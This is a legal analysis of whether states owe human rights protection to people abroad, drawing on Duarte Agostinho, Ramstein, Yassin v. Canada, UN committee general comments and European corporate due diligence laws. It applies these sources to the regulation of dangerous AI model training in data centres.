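*Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2024, arose from the wildfires that killed more than a hundred people in Portugal in 2017. Three of the applicants, Cláudia, Martim and Mariana Duarte Agostinho, lived less than an hour's drive from where more than sixty people died that summer. Ash covered their garden, and Martim missed several days of school because of the smoke. In September 2020, they and three other young people, the youngest aged eight, filed a complaint against Portugal and 32 other European states, but later dropped Ukraine.

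The applicants blamed these states for emissions on their own territory, for exporting fossil fuels, for importing goods whose production caused emissions, and for letting companies contribute to emissions overseas. They conceded that their situation did not fit any kind of jurisdiction the court had accepted outside a state's territory, and asked it to recognise a new one because of the special features of climate change. They argued that the states had known about the danger for decades, that the states controlled both the emissions and the applicants' "Convention interests" (interests the European Convention protects, such as life and health), and that Portugal could not protect them alone. They suggested that the court could limit the new rule to people in the Convention's member states.

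The court accepted much of their factual case. It agreed that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, and that these emissions have some causal connection with harm to people abroad, who have no say in those states' democratic process. It called climate change a problem "of a truly existential nature for humankind". But it held unanimously that none of this could create jurisdiction.

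The court's main reason was that jurisdiction requires a state to control the person, not just her interests. The court left aside its cases about intentional killings by state agents. It had also consistently held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over someone abroad merely by making, or being able to make, a decision that affects her. The seriousness of the threat could not change this, because a court must establish jurisdiction before it considers what the state should have done.

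The applicants' test would also have let almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, bring a claim against any member state. This would have turned the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". The court considered it artificial to limit the test to Europe. Emissions come from basic human activities such as farming, transport and housing, and their effects are so diffuse that it is hard to trace harm abroad to a particular state.

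The court rejected the applicants' fear of a gap in protection because each state must answer for its own share of the problem. It was not persuaded by treaties on cross-border environmental harm, which govern relations between states and do not place the victims under the polluting state's jurisdiction. It noted Opinion 23/17 and *Sacchi* but said they used a different notion of jurisdiction. The complaint against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts.

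The decision makes it very unlikely that someone outside Britain or France could use the European Convention to complain about an AI developer there. A claimant could still try to distinguish the case, because only a few companies train the most capable models, they do so in data centres that a government can locate, and training a model is not a basic human activity like heating a house. It would also often be easier to trace a dangerous model to its source than to show whose carbon dioxide had caused a heatwave. These differences address the court's concerns about diffuse causes but not its main objection, because a government that controls a data centre has no more control over people abroad than one that controls a power station. The number of possible claimants would also be just as large.

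### What the International Court left undecided

In the International Court of Justice's climate proceedings, Germany and the United States argued against human rights obligations to people abroad harmed by a state's emissions, while several countries of the Global South argued for them. In its July 2025 opinion, the court held that human rights law requires states to protect the climate system, but it did not decide when a state owes this duty to people outside its territory. It said this depends on the provisions of each treaty.

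The opinion therefore doesn't settle the dispute in favor of either side. The Inter-American and European courts could both be right, since they interpret different treaties. But the court also didn't decide whether the ICCPR, the treaty most likely to bind B, protects C's population. The customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers damage in other countries, but B owes that duty to states rather than to individuals.

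### Ramstein

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has taken a middle position. In the 2021 *Neubauer* climate case, it left open whether Germany owed any protection to the complainants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. It ruled on a similar question on 15 July 2025, in a case about American drone strikes.

Two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in a strike in August 2012 sued Germany because the signals that control American drones pass through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in the west of the country. In 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster ordered the German government to examine whether American operations using Ramstein complied with international law, and to press the United States to comply if necessary. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order the following year, and the men took their case to the Constitutional Court.

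The Constitutional Court said that Germany has a general mandate to protect human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even when the people at risk are foreigners abroad. This mandate becomes a specific duty towards particular people only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of the international law that protects life.

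The claim failed on the second condition. The complainants argued that the United States treated too many people as lawful targets. The judges gave the German government room to form its own view of a disputed legal question, and thought the American criteria were defensible. Since this decided the case, the judgment gives little guidance on how much a facility in Germany must contribute to harm abroad for the connection to be sufficient.

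*Ramstein* binds only German authorities and applies the German constitution, but it helps claimants elsewhere because the court accepted that a state can have a duty to protect foreigners who are neither on its territory nor in its custody. The second condition, systematic violations of international law, would be hard to apply to AI. The United States can violate international law by killing people who are not lawful targets, but a private developer has no duties under human rights treaties to violate. A model that accidentally helps a terrorist does not fit the idea of systematic violations either. A German court would therefore have to adapt the condition before it could protect people abroad from a dangerous company.

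### The American reading of the ICCPR

The United States says it owes ICCPR rights only to people who are both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Its delegation, led by Eleanor Roosevelt, proposed the reference to territory in 1950, when American troops were still in Germany, Austria and Japan. The United States did not want a duty to legislate for the people of occupied countries. Its officials explained this reading of the treaty to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1995 and repeated it in 2014.

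Several arguments count against this reading. Article 12(4) gives everyone the right to enter their own country, which would be nearly useless if only people already inside could claim it. In the 1981 case of Sergio López Burgos, a trade unionist whom Uruguayan agents had seized in Buenos Aires, the Committee called it "unconscionable" to let a state commit violations abroad that the ICCPR forbids at home. The International Court of Justice held in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that the ICCPR covers what a state does in exercising its jurisdiction outside its own territory. Roosevelt's concern about occupied countries does not show that the drafters wanted to leave state agents free to kidnap or kill people elsewhere.

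These arguments are strong, but they mostly concern a state's own agents. In his 2010 memorandum, which rejected the official position, State Department legal adviser Harold Koh concluded that the United States must *respect* the rights of people abroad when it exercises authority or effective control over them. But he concluded that the duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from private companies, applies only to people who meet both conditions. So even Koh's reading, which the Obama administration declined to adopt, would not help the people of C if B were the United States.

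Koh's reason for the limit was that a state trying to protect people abroad would interfere with another government's authority. This is less convincing when the dangerous activity is at home, because American inspectors could visit a data centre in Texas without interfering with any other government's authority. A claimant could accept Koh's reasoning and still argue that the duty to ensure rights should cover foreigners when the government can protect them without acting outside its own territory. But she would be asking judges to read the duty more broadly than the word "territory" suggests, and the government would answer that the United States never agreed to a broader duty.

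### A political relation or a power to harm

The legal dispute partly reflects a disagreement about what human rights are. On one view, they govern the relation between a state and the people subject to its authority. In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), the philosopher Charles Beitz gives each state primary responsibility for its own residents, with other states and international bodies stepping in if that state fails. On the other view, people have human rights simply because they are human, so a state that could kill someone has a reason not to, wherever she lives.

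The legal theorist Samantha Besson makes the most careful case against the causal model in *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*. She argues that a state owes someone a human rights duty only if it has effective control over that person. Control over the source of the danger shows only that the state could have acted, which matters when a court judges how much care it took. Besson thinks the UN committees and the Inter-American Court have confused whether a state owed a duty with whether it took enough care, and so treat a mere capacity to harm someone as enough to give that person a right.

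She does not think B should be free to ignore the danger. Environmental law may require B to prevent harm abroad, and all states share a responsibility to help C protect its own people. If a victim from C sued in B's courts, B would also owe the victim procedural rights such as a fair hearing. But those procedural rights are the only part of this that the victim could claim B owed to her.

The factory by the border is the best reply to both Beitz and Besson. If its fumes violate the rights of a villager on one side, it is hard to see why they do not violate the rights of a villager a mile away on the other. If the second villager has rights only against her own government, which cannot close the factory, she has no effective protection, even though the Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets out to secure rights for everyone. Environmental law fills the gap only if her government chooses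 to complain. Her safety then depends on her own government's diplomacy or the other government's goodwill, and she has no right to the protection they provide.

This is a good moral argument for the causal model, and it does not depend on whether human rights come from human dignity or from political practice. It is weaker as an argument about existing law, because a treaty can leave gaps that it would be better to close.

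Supporters of the causal model also have to answer the European Court's concern about duties without limit. B would certainly owe protection from a global catastrophe to a vast number of people, but the work required of it would grow much less. The same inspection protects a resident and a foreigner, so B would not need a separate one for each country. Nor would B have to feed people in C, run their hospitals or guard them against dangers that begin elsewhere, because the duty covers only what B controls.

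It could still make a large difference to how much B must spend. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the world means 8.2 million expected deaths. If B has 82 million people, about as many as Germany, far fewer of those deaths would be in B:

0.001 × 82,000,000 = 82,000 expected deaths in B

The danger looks a hundred times larger when foreigners count, though a judge would not decide the case on these figures alone. A court that considered only B's residents might accept that an expensive moratorium was disproportionate, while one that considered everybody might not. The causal model would therefore affect the outcome even where B's own residents were already entitled to some protection. Courts can address the fear of unlimited lawsuits more easily, by restricting who may sue, as the European Court did for individuals in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

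### Whether the principle clearly covers AI

Druzin and colleagues base their view that the principle clearly covers AI on paragraphs 101 to 103 of the Inter-American Court's Opinion 23/17. They say the court's statement was about climate change, although Colombia had asked about construction projects in the Caribbean. They cite no contrary authority here, even though the European Court had decided *Duarte Agostinho* the year before their article appeared.

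It is not settled that states owe people abroad protection from activity at home. The Inter-American Court itself called jurisdiction over people abroad exceptional, and only some other bodies have accepted its reasoning. For a person in C, the answer would depend on where the data centre was. If it was in France, she could not expect to succeed at the European Court, but she could try the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets jurisdiction under the ICCPR more broadly. If it was in Britain or the United States, she could not bring a complaint to that Committee, and the American government would also reject the Committee's interpretation.

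Even a court that accepted the causal model would have to decide whether AI fits it:

- **The causal link.** The UN Human Rights Committee requires a "direct" effect. If a terrorist followed a model's instructions for making a pathogen, B could argue, as it could under the International Law Commission's articles, that the terrorist's decision came between the model and the harm. A claimant could reply that misuse was exactly what B should have foreseen.
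- **The timing.** In paragraph 101 the Inter-American Court described people as under the state's jurisdiction "when transboundary damage occurs". In the next paragraph it mentioned potential victims and a duty to prevent harm. A claimant would have to rely on that second passage, since a ruling after a catastrophe could come too late for everyone.
- **Control.** B controls the data centre while the model is there. If the developer publishes the model's weights or thieves copy them, people can run it in other countries where B has no power. B's failure would then be that it allowed the release or did not require adequate security while it still could.

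Despite these problems, a judge who accepted Opinion 23/17 could reasonably extend it to a data centre whose dangers were well documented, although this would be developing the law. The government has the same power to prevent the harm as it would with a chemical plant.

The largest dangers would also reach B's own residents, who may be better placed to bring the claim because they would not need the causal model. The people of C need that model most when the harm would stay outside B, for example if a system developed in B could disable C's power grid but not B's.

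## Whether a state must regulate its companies' conduct abroad

If a company from state A is training an AI system in a data centre in state B, A cannot switch off the data centre, but it can make laws for the company, question its directors and fine it. People who argue that A has a duty to do this often conflate three claims. The first is that a home state *may* regulate what its companies do abroad, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that it *should*, under standards that governments have endorsed but that create no obligation. The third is that it *must*, so that doing nothing violates the rights of people in other states, and this is still in dispute.

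### What a home state may do

A state's power to make laws mostly stops at its border, partly because people elsewhere have no say in those laws. O'Brien (2018), in *The Home State Duty to Regulate the Human Rights Impacts of TNCs*, lists four connections that let a state make rules for conduct abroad without the other state's consent:

- **Nationality:** the person or company that acts belongs to the state.
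- **Nationality of the victims:** the conduct harms the state's own people.
- **Protection:** the conduct damages the state's vital interests.
- **Universality:** the conduct damages the international community as a whole. States rely on this mainly for crimes such as genocide, so it would not easily cover a careless training run.

Nationality gives A the clearest power over its company. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice linked a company's nationality to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. A subsidiary registered in B therefore has B's nationality, even if a company in A owns every share. A can tell the parent company to change how the subsidiary behaves, but direct orders to the subsidiary can lead to disputes with other states. In 1982 the United States banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment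 for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments protested that the United States had no right to legislate for companies registered in Europe, and it lifted the ban within months.

The power to make a rule also differs from the power to enforce it. A's inspectors cannot enter the data centre without B's consent, but they can demand records from headquarters, and A's courts can fine the parent company or seize its assets in A.

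B might still complain that A is interfering in its affairs. In *The State Duty to Protect Against Human Rights Violations* (2018), Krajewski responds by citing the International Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which forbids intervention in matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system. He argues that protecting fundamental rights is not such a matter, because states have accepted international obligations to protect them. His argument is weaker if B has joined few human rights treaties. But if A only forbids its own company to run an unsafe project, B can still let other companies run one.

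### Why "should" is not "must"

Under Principle 2 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states should "set out clearly the expectation" that companies based in their territory respect human rights throughout their operations. The UN committee on racial discrimination asked Canada in 2007 and the United States in 2008 to prevent their companies from harming indigenous peoples abroad. In 2012 the UN Human Rights Committee encouraged Germany to strengthen remedies for people harmed by German companies abroad. In its latest review of Canada, the Human Rights Committee called on the country to hold its companies to account more effectively, according to the Peter A. Allard School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Urges Canada to Guarantee Reparations* (2026).

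A state does not break a treaty just by ignoring such a request. To show a breach, a claimant needs a legal source that obliges the state to regulate its companies' conduct abroad.

### The right to life and activities partly at home

Supporters of a duty often start with paragraph 22 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*. Under its first sentence, host states must protect people from foreign companies operating on their territory, so B would have to supervise A's company whatever A does.

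The second sentence is the one about harm to people abroad. It covers activities that take place "in whole or in part" within a state's territory, or in other places subject to its jurisdiction, including the activities of companies "based in their territory or subject to their jurisdiction". The phrase about companies gives an example of activities that take place at least partly at home, although read alone it would seem to cover everything that A's companies do anywhere. On this reading, A has a duty if some of the relevant work happens in A, but not merely because the company is registered there.

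The Committee had gone further a year earlier, in a case that the claimants lost.

### Yassin v. Canada

Bil'in is a Palestinian village in the occupied West Bank. In 1991 Israel declared some of the village's land state property, and a neighbourhood of an Israeli settlement now stands there. According to the villagers, two companies registered in Quebec, Green Park International and Green Mount International, were among the main builders and sellers of the neighbourhood's flats. The neighbourhood took up about 70 hectares, a quarter of the village's historical land, and builders uprooted olive trees that the villagers' grandparents had planted.

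The villagers first went to court in Israel. One case forced the separation barrier to be moved, which returned some land, but the challenges to the settlement itself failed. In 2008 they sued the companies in Quebec. The judge declined to hear the case because Israeli courts were better placed to do so. The companies had registered in Quebec only for Israeli tax reasons and owned nothing in Canada, and their president lived in Israel. The villagers also failed in the higher Canadian courts.

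In 2013 the villagers complained that Canada had failed to regulate the companies and had given the villagers no remedy. They relied on the ban on inhuman treatment and the rights to free movement, home and culture, but not on the right to life. The outcome is in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017), usually called *Yassin v. Canada*.

The Committee accepted the most important part of the villagers' legal argument. The companies were domiciled and paid taxes in Canada, so they were within its territory and jurisdiction. The Committee said that in some situations a state must ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair people's rights through their activities abroad, particularly when the violations are as serious as those the villagers alleged.

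But it declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not shown enough of a connection between Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and the harm. They had given too little information about three things:

- what rules Canada already had for the companies, and whether it could regulate them effectively;
- what exactly the companies had done, and how that had affected each claimant;
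- what Canada could reasonably have known, including whether it could have foreseen the consequences.

A better-prepared claimant could supply much of this, especially against a company with a real headquarters in the state. The two companies in *Yassin* had almost no presence in Canada, which made the duty unusually hard to establish.

However, the ICCPR protects people within a state's jurisdiction, and the Committee found only that the companies were within it. Two members, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, noted this gap in a separate opinion. They proposed that a state has indirect power over people abroad if it has enough influence over the company that affects them. Under their test, the state must be able to regulate the company and must actually know about its activities and their "necessary and foreseeable" consequences.

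A claim about catastrophic risk would be unlikely to meet this test, because a pandemic might be a foreseeable consequence of training a dangerous model but would hardly be a necessary one. The test also requires actual knowledge, which would favour a government that had never looked into what its companies were doing. The Committee did not adopt this test, and *General comment No. 36* requires only a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect.

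*Yassin* is not binding, and the statement about companies abroad was not necessary to the result.

### The broader claim under the economic and social rights treaty

Two weeks after *Yassin*, the UN published the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 24*, on business and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). The committee wrote that states must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies they can control, especially if victims have no effective remedy where the harm occurs. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a reasonably foreseeable violation. It can be responsible even if other causes contributed to the violation. The committee gave mining and oil projects, whose risks are well documented, as examples of activities that call for particular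 care.

The committee considers that a company belongs to a state if it is incorporated there or has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business there. It says the state should require such companies to use their best efforts to ensure that their subsidiaries and business partners, wherever located, respect rights. The committee does not regard this as extraterritorial lawmaking, because the state is giving orders only to a domestic company.

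This goes well beyond *General comment No. 36*, because no part of the activity has to take place in the home state. It also applies to China, so someone abroad who feared a pandemic from a Chinese company's project could rely on the right to health. They could not do so if the company were American, because the United States has not ratified the ICESCR.

The committee based the duty mainly on the text of the ICESCR, which mentions international cooperation and has no general clause limiting the treaty to people within a state's jurisdiction. It also cited the International Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, but that opinion is weaker support than it may appear. As O'Brien explains, the court said the treaty covered a state's own territory and territory over which it exercises territorial jurisdiction, such as land under occupation. Registering a company does not give a state territorial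 jurisdiction over the places where that company mines abroad.

The committee's wording also varies in strength. It wrote that states are "required" to prevent abuses abroad, then that they "may seek to regulate" companies based in their territory, and then that they "should" require best efforts. A government could argue that only the first is an obligation, and that the later paragraphs leave the government free to choose how to meet that obligation.

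### Expert principles and the climate opinion

The 2011 Maastricht Principles on extraterritorial obligations, written by a group of experts and separate from the 2023 principles on future generations, state the duty most broadly. Under Principle 25, a state must protect economic, social and cultural rights against a company that is registered there or has its centre of activity, main place of business or "substantial business activities" there. Several states could therefore owe the duty for the same company. Principle 9 also gives a state obligations wherever it can exercise "decisive influence" in accordance with international law, so states would largely be obliged to act where they have the power to do so.

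The villagers in *Yassin* called these principles a restatement of existing law, while Canada described them as the views of prominent scholars, with very limited value for interpreting the ICCPR. Canada was right about their legal status, although the economic and social rights committee has since cited them. They are most useful to a claimant for explaining how the duty could work, once another source has established that it exists.

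In paragraph 347 of its 2025 climate opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states must regulate both companies based in their territory and companies that operate there, according to Verfassungsblog's *Corporations, Climate, and the Court* (2025). If a Canadian company runs mines in Peru and Bolivia, all three countries would have a duty to regulate it. The article calls this a way to close a "major loophole", since companies can create subsidiaries abroad that have no assets for victims to claim.

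Paragraph 347 is the clearest statement by a court that the home state has a duty of its own. But the opinion is advisory and about the climate, and Canada has not joined the American Convention. The court's test for jurisdiction over people abroad also requires a causal link with an event in the state's territory. A decision in Toronto to dig a mine in Peru could provide that link, but registration there alone probably could not.

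An advisory opinion can still influence later cases. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) notes that the Inter-American Court has long claimed that its opinions have "undeniable legal effects", and that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has treated an International Court of Justice opinion similarly.

### What the Guiding Principles leave open

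According to the official commentary to Principle 2 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states are "not generally required" by human rights law to regulate their companies' activities abroad. They are also not generally prohibited from doing so if they have a recognised basis of jurisdiction. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles after years of consultation with governments and companies, so the commentary is better evidence of what states accept than an expert declaration is.

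Supporters of a duty reply that the law has changed since 2011. The legal scholar Olivier De Schutter accepted in 2010 that human rights treaties did not require home states to act. By 2016 he thought they did, and that the Guiding Principles had set a standard "clearly below" current law. According to O'Brien, he relied largely on repeated statements by UN committees and the support these had received from scholars, campaigners and the International Court. This is real evidence of a change in the law, but little of it shows that governments had changed their minds.

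De Frouville and Ben Achour replied that the absence of a *general* requirement does not mean a state never has an obligation. The UN's working group on business and human rights likewise accepts that obligations exist on particular issues.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) specifically requires each party to extend its criminal law to forbidden activities that its nationals carry out anywhere in the world. The drafters applied this rule only to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so even this convention does not require states to cover companies' conduct abroad. A claimant could answer that human rights treaties use broader language and need no separate rule for each danger, but the convention shows that states can write an explicit duty to regulate conduct abroad when they want one.

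### Canada's objections

Canada told the Committee in *Yassin* that it had no jurisdiction of any kind over people in Bil'in, because no Canadian official had done anything there and Canadian law did not govern house building in the West Bank. It also argued that UN committees had only encouraged states to use a power they already had, and had carefully worded their requests to avoid asserting an obligation.

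This argument described the requests fairly when Canada made it in 2014, but it is less convincing now because in 2017 one committee wrote that states are "required" to act and another that they sometimes have "an obligation" to. The point about jurisdiction remains strong because the Committee did not properly answer it. The objection that Canada had only a tenuous link with the companies would not help a state where a company has its laboratories, directors and most of its staff.

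### O'Brien's rebuttal

According to O'Brien, supporters of a duty argue from two premises. International law lets states regulate their companies abroad, and human rights treaties require states to protect people from companies at home. Supporters conclude that this duty to protect applies wherever a state has influence, but she thinks the conclusion does not follow.

In her view, supporters confuse the two meanings of jurisdiction. State A's power to make laws for its company is prescriptive jurisdiction. Whether A has human rights duties to a villager in State B depends on A's relation to the villager, and registering a company in A does not create that relation. She accepts that states must sometimes protect people from private companies, but says this duty also applies only to people within the state's jurisdiction.

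She also points out that courts have mostly recognised duties abroad in cases of occupation, abduction or secret detention, where nobody else could protect the victims. People harmed by a foreign company, she says, usually live in a country with its own laws, courts and human rights obligations. That description fits a peaceful democracy better than it fits the settings of many of the best-known cases involving companies. In the West Bank, for example, the villagers' own authorities could not control what the companies built.

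She also argues in her article that a company's acts abroad do not normally count as acts of its home state, except perhaps if the state owns or controls the company. The economic and social rights committee agrees. But A may still have failed in its own duty to make and enforce laws, even if the company's conduct does not count as A's.

Krajewski responds to O'Brien by starting from the older rule between states that a state may not let people use its territory to cause serious harm in other countries. Since a state must also protect human rights against private companies, he thinks it must stop companies on its territory from seriously violating rights abroad when the violation is predictable and preventable. Otherwise, he argues, human rights law would protect the environment of other countries better than their people. He also argues that home states have a responsibility of their own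 because they profit from their companies' foreign business, so they are not only making up for weak governments elsewhere.

Krajewski's argument is the best moral case for the duty, but combining the two rules does not create the duty he needs, because neither rule gives people outside state A's jurisdiction any rights against it. Krajewski thinks the debate about jurisdiction misses the point, but a court cannot ignore a limit in the treaty. He acknowledged that no human rights court or committee had yet applied the older rule in this way.

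Since O'Brien wrote, *General comment No. 36* and the 2025 climate opinion have supported a duty, while the European Court's decision in *Duarte Agostinho* has supported her reading. Her reading is still the better account of the European Convention, but it no longer describes the position of the UN committees or the Inter-American Court.

### Besson on due diligence

Besson objects to the causal model on the ground that a state's ability to prevent harm does not create a duty to prevent it. This objection also applies to home states. Similarly, being a good swimmer does not by itself give a passer-by a legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger.

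She accuses the two members in *Yassin* of this mistake. They test for jurisdiction by asking whether the state knew about the harm and could regulate the company, and a court would later ask nearly the same questions about due diligence.

A supporter could reply that the link is the state's legal authority over the company, which a bystander lacks. State A created the company's legal personality, taxes it and can dissolve it, so A is more like the owner of a dangerous dog than a swimmer on the beach. Besson suggests that the committees' statements may describe part of a general responsibility that she thinks all states share, but that nobody in State B could claim as a right.

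She would prefer to close the gap by giving companies their own duties under international law. *Band aids Don't Fix Bullet Holes* instead argues for keeping the duties with states but widening the jurisdiction they are expected to use. Either change would need more agreement among governments than exists today.

### The home state's own residents

O'Brien's and Besson's objections do not affect a claim by someone who lives in state A and fears a pandemic that starts in state B. A already owes her protection, and regulating its own company's work in B is one measure it can take. A's power to act abroad affects what this duty requires but does not create it.

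For a danger that could reach everyone, this is a firmer basis than any of the arguments about foreigners. Courts have not tested it much, since the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız* and the mudslides in *Budayeva* were inside the states that lost those cases. A could also argue that the company would leave if regulated, so regulation would have no real prospect of reducing the danger.

The claim protects people in B and C only indirectly. A might satisfy its duty to its own residents by stockpiling vaccines and preparing its hospitals, which would not protect anyone else.

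### How the answer depends on the company's link to home

The argument for a duty to people abroad becomes weaker as the harmful conduct moves further from the company's headquarters:

| Link to the home state | May it regulate? | Must it, to protect people abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions at headquarters | Yes, as conduct on its own territory | Well supported before the UN committees and the Inter-American Court, but not at the European Court |
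| A subsidiary abroad that the company controls | Yes, through the parent company | Contested |
| An independent supplier abroad | Yes, by regulating what the buyer does | Contested, with less support than for a subsidiary |
| A customer abroad | Yes, by regulating the sale | Unsupported for what the customer does, unless the claim is really about decisions at home |
| A company that has moved its headquarters | Only as far as a connection remains | Contested if only registration remains, and unsupported once every connection has gone |

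Head-office decisions can turn a case about conduct abroad into one about conduct at home. Suppose engineers in A design the training run, managers in A refuse to pay for better security, and directors in A approve the model's release. The computers are in B, but much of the conduct that makes the project dangerous happens in A. The project therefore fits the words "in whole or in part" in *General comment No. 36*, and A can obtain the documents and stop the decision without acting in B. People in C then stand in much the same relation to A as to B, so anyone who accepts the causal model for the data centre should accept it for the head office.

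A claimant would still have to connect the decisions to the danger. A decision at home to approve a subsidiary's annual budget would rarely have a direct effect on anyone's life, but a decision to overrule its safety staff could. Evidence of decisions made at home can matter in national courts too. The villagers in *Yassin* cited an earlier case about a mining company's alleged complicity in massacres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Quebec's appeal court found in that case that Canadian courts had no jurisdiction without a link to activities in Canada.

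If local managers run *a controlled subsidiary* without much direction, less of the conduct takes place in A, but the parent can usually still replace the managers or withdraw the money. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights complains that parent companies routinely avoid liability by relying on the separate legal identity of subsidiaries they could have influenced. It says A must make the parent supervise them. The ICCPR offers less support for this duty, because *Yassin* and *General comment No. 36* do not explain when a parent's power over a subsidiary is enough to create it.

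A company's only tie to *a supplier* is a contract, but the buyer may still contribute to the harm. Krajewski gives the example of a company whose demand for fast, cheap production leads a factory to use unsafe working practices. State A could forbid buyers to impose such terms, and the economic and social rights committee's "best efforts" standard covers suppliers. But that standard requires less of a buyer than of a company with full control, and a buyer with one small contract may have no influence at all. If an AI company rents a data centre but directs the training itself, the company's own conduct is the better target for regulation, however the contract describes the data centre's owner.

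A customer makes its own decisions after the sale. The committee's examples of business partners are suppliers, franchisees and subcontractors, not customers. Lawyers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by challenging the company's decision to sell. Mexico sued American gun companies in 2021 and also asked the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion on arms producers' obligations. According to *Corporate Duties of the Arms Industry at the Inter-American Court*, Mexico blamed the companies' own decisions to design, advertise and sell guns in ways they knew would supply criminals in Mexico. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the lawsuit in 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales. A claim about an AI model could also challenge the decision to sell, and would be more likely to succeed if the company knew that a particular customer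 was dangerous.

A state may still have a duty to regulate a company that moves its headquarters abroad. Under *General Comment No. 24*, the duty applies if the company is incorporated in the state or has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business there, so state A must still regulate a company incorporated there even if its directors have left. *Yassin* supports this in principle, but also shows that a claim is hard to win if registration is the only connection left. Once the company has no remaining connection to A, A has no general duty to control its later conduct. A could still have breached its duty earlier, for example by letting the company take a dangerous model abroad without adequate security. The new home state becomes responsible after the move, but if that state is the United Arab Emirates, neither covenant binds it.

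## Laws that already reach companies across borders

France, Germany and the European Union have passed laws that require large companies to look for harm they may be doing to people in other countries. The EU also regulates AI models offered on its market, wherever they come from. These laws show that governments can regulate conduct abroad, but there is little sign that lawmakers passed them because they thought international law required it.

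### Corporate due diligence in France and Germany

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. France responded with its "duty of vigilance" law of 27 March 2017. It applies to companies with their registered office in France that have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must cover the company, the subsidiaries it controls, and its regular suppliers and subcontractors.

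Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can claim damages if they prove that compliance would have avoided the harm. Parliament also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the obligations were too vague to support a penalty. In June 2025 the Paris court of appeal upheld an order requiring the postal company La Poste to improve its plan.

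The law does not mention customers. In 2022 campaign groups sued Idemia, a French company that had supplied biometric equipment for Kenya's digital identity scheme, arguing that its plan neglected the risks to Kenyans. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether selling a product that a customer may misuse counts as one of a company's own activities.

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (2021) applies to companies with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there. They must check their own business and direct suppliers, and look further down the chain if they have concrete indications of abuse. The authorities can fine a company or exclude it from public contracts, but a breach of the Act does not by itself entitle victims to damages. The Act does not cover what customers do with a product after delivery, because the supply chain ends there.

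These laws miss most frontier developers. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, calculated that Google and Microsoft had enough German employees to fall under the German Act but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The French law does not cover Mistral, which had only a few hundred employees in 2025. Johnston studied harm from making AI, such as the low-paid work of Kenyans who processed violent text to help train ChatGPT. Laws written with garment factories in mind suit that problem well, but they were not meant to address harm from using AI, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

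### The EU directive after the cuts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) was supposed to extend corporate due diligence to the whole EU. Before it applied to anyone, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package known as Omnibus I, cut it back sharply:

| | As adopted in 2024 | After February 2026 |
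|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Companies from outside the EU | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
| Highest possible fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' claims for damages | Under an EU-wide liability rule | Only if national law makes the company liable |
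| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | Abolished |
| Routine review of measures | At least every year | At least every five years |
| Start date | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |

A company is covered only if it passes the thresholds two years running, and a parent company counts its whole group toward them. The directive binds member states, which have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, so no company has duties under it yet.

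A company from outside the EU has to meet only the turnover threshold, not the employee one. Alphabet and Microsoft easily meet it. In 2025 Johnston expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pass the old threshold soon, but the new one is more than three times as high. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, and roughly a sixth of that would have had to come from the EU to meet the new threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic could well qualify by 2029. Mistral, as an EU company, would also need more than 5,000 employees, so the directive may cover the large American developers but not Europe's best-known one.

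The directive covers a qualifying company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries and those of business partners in its "chain of activities". If a developer from state A directs a training run in a rented data centre in state B, the training is its own operation and the data centre's owner is a supplier. Careless security during the run could therefore breach the directive if it endangered people's lives.

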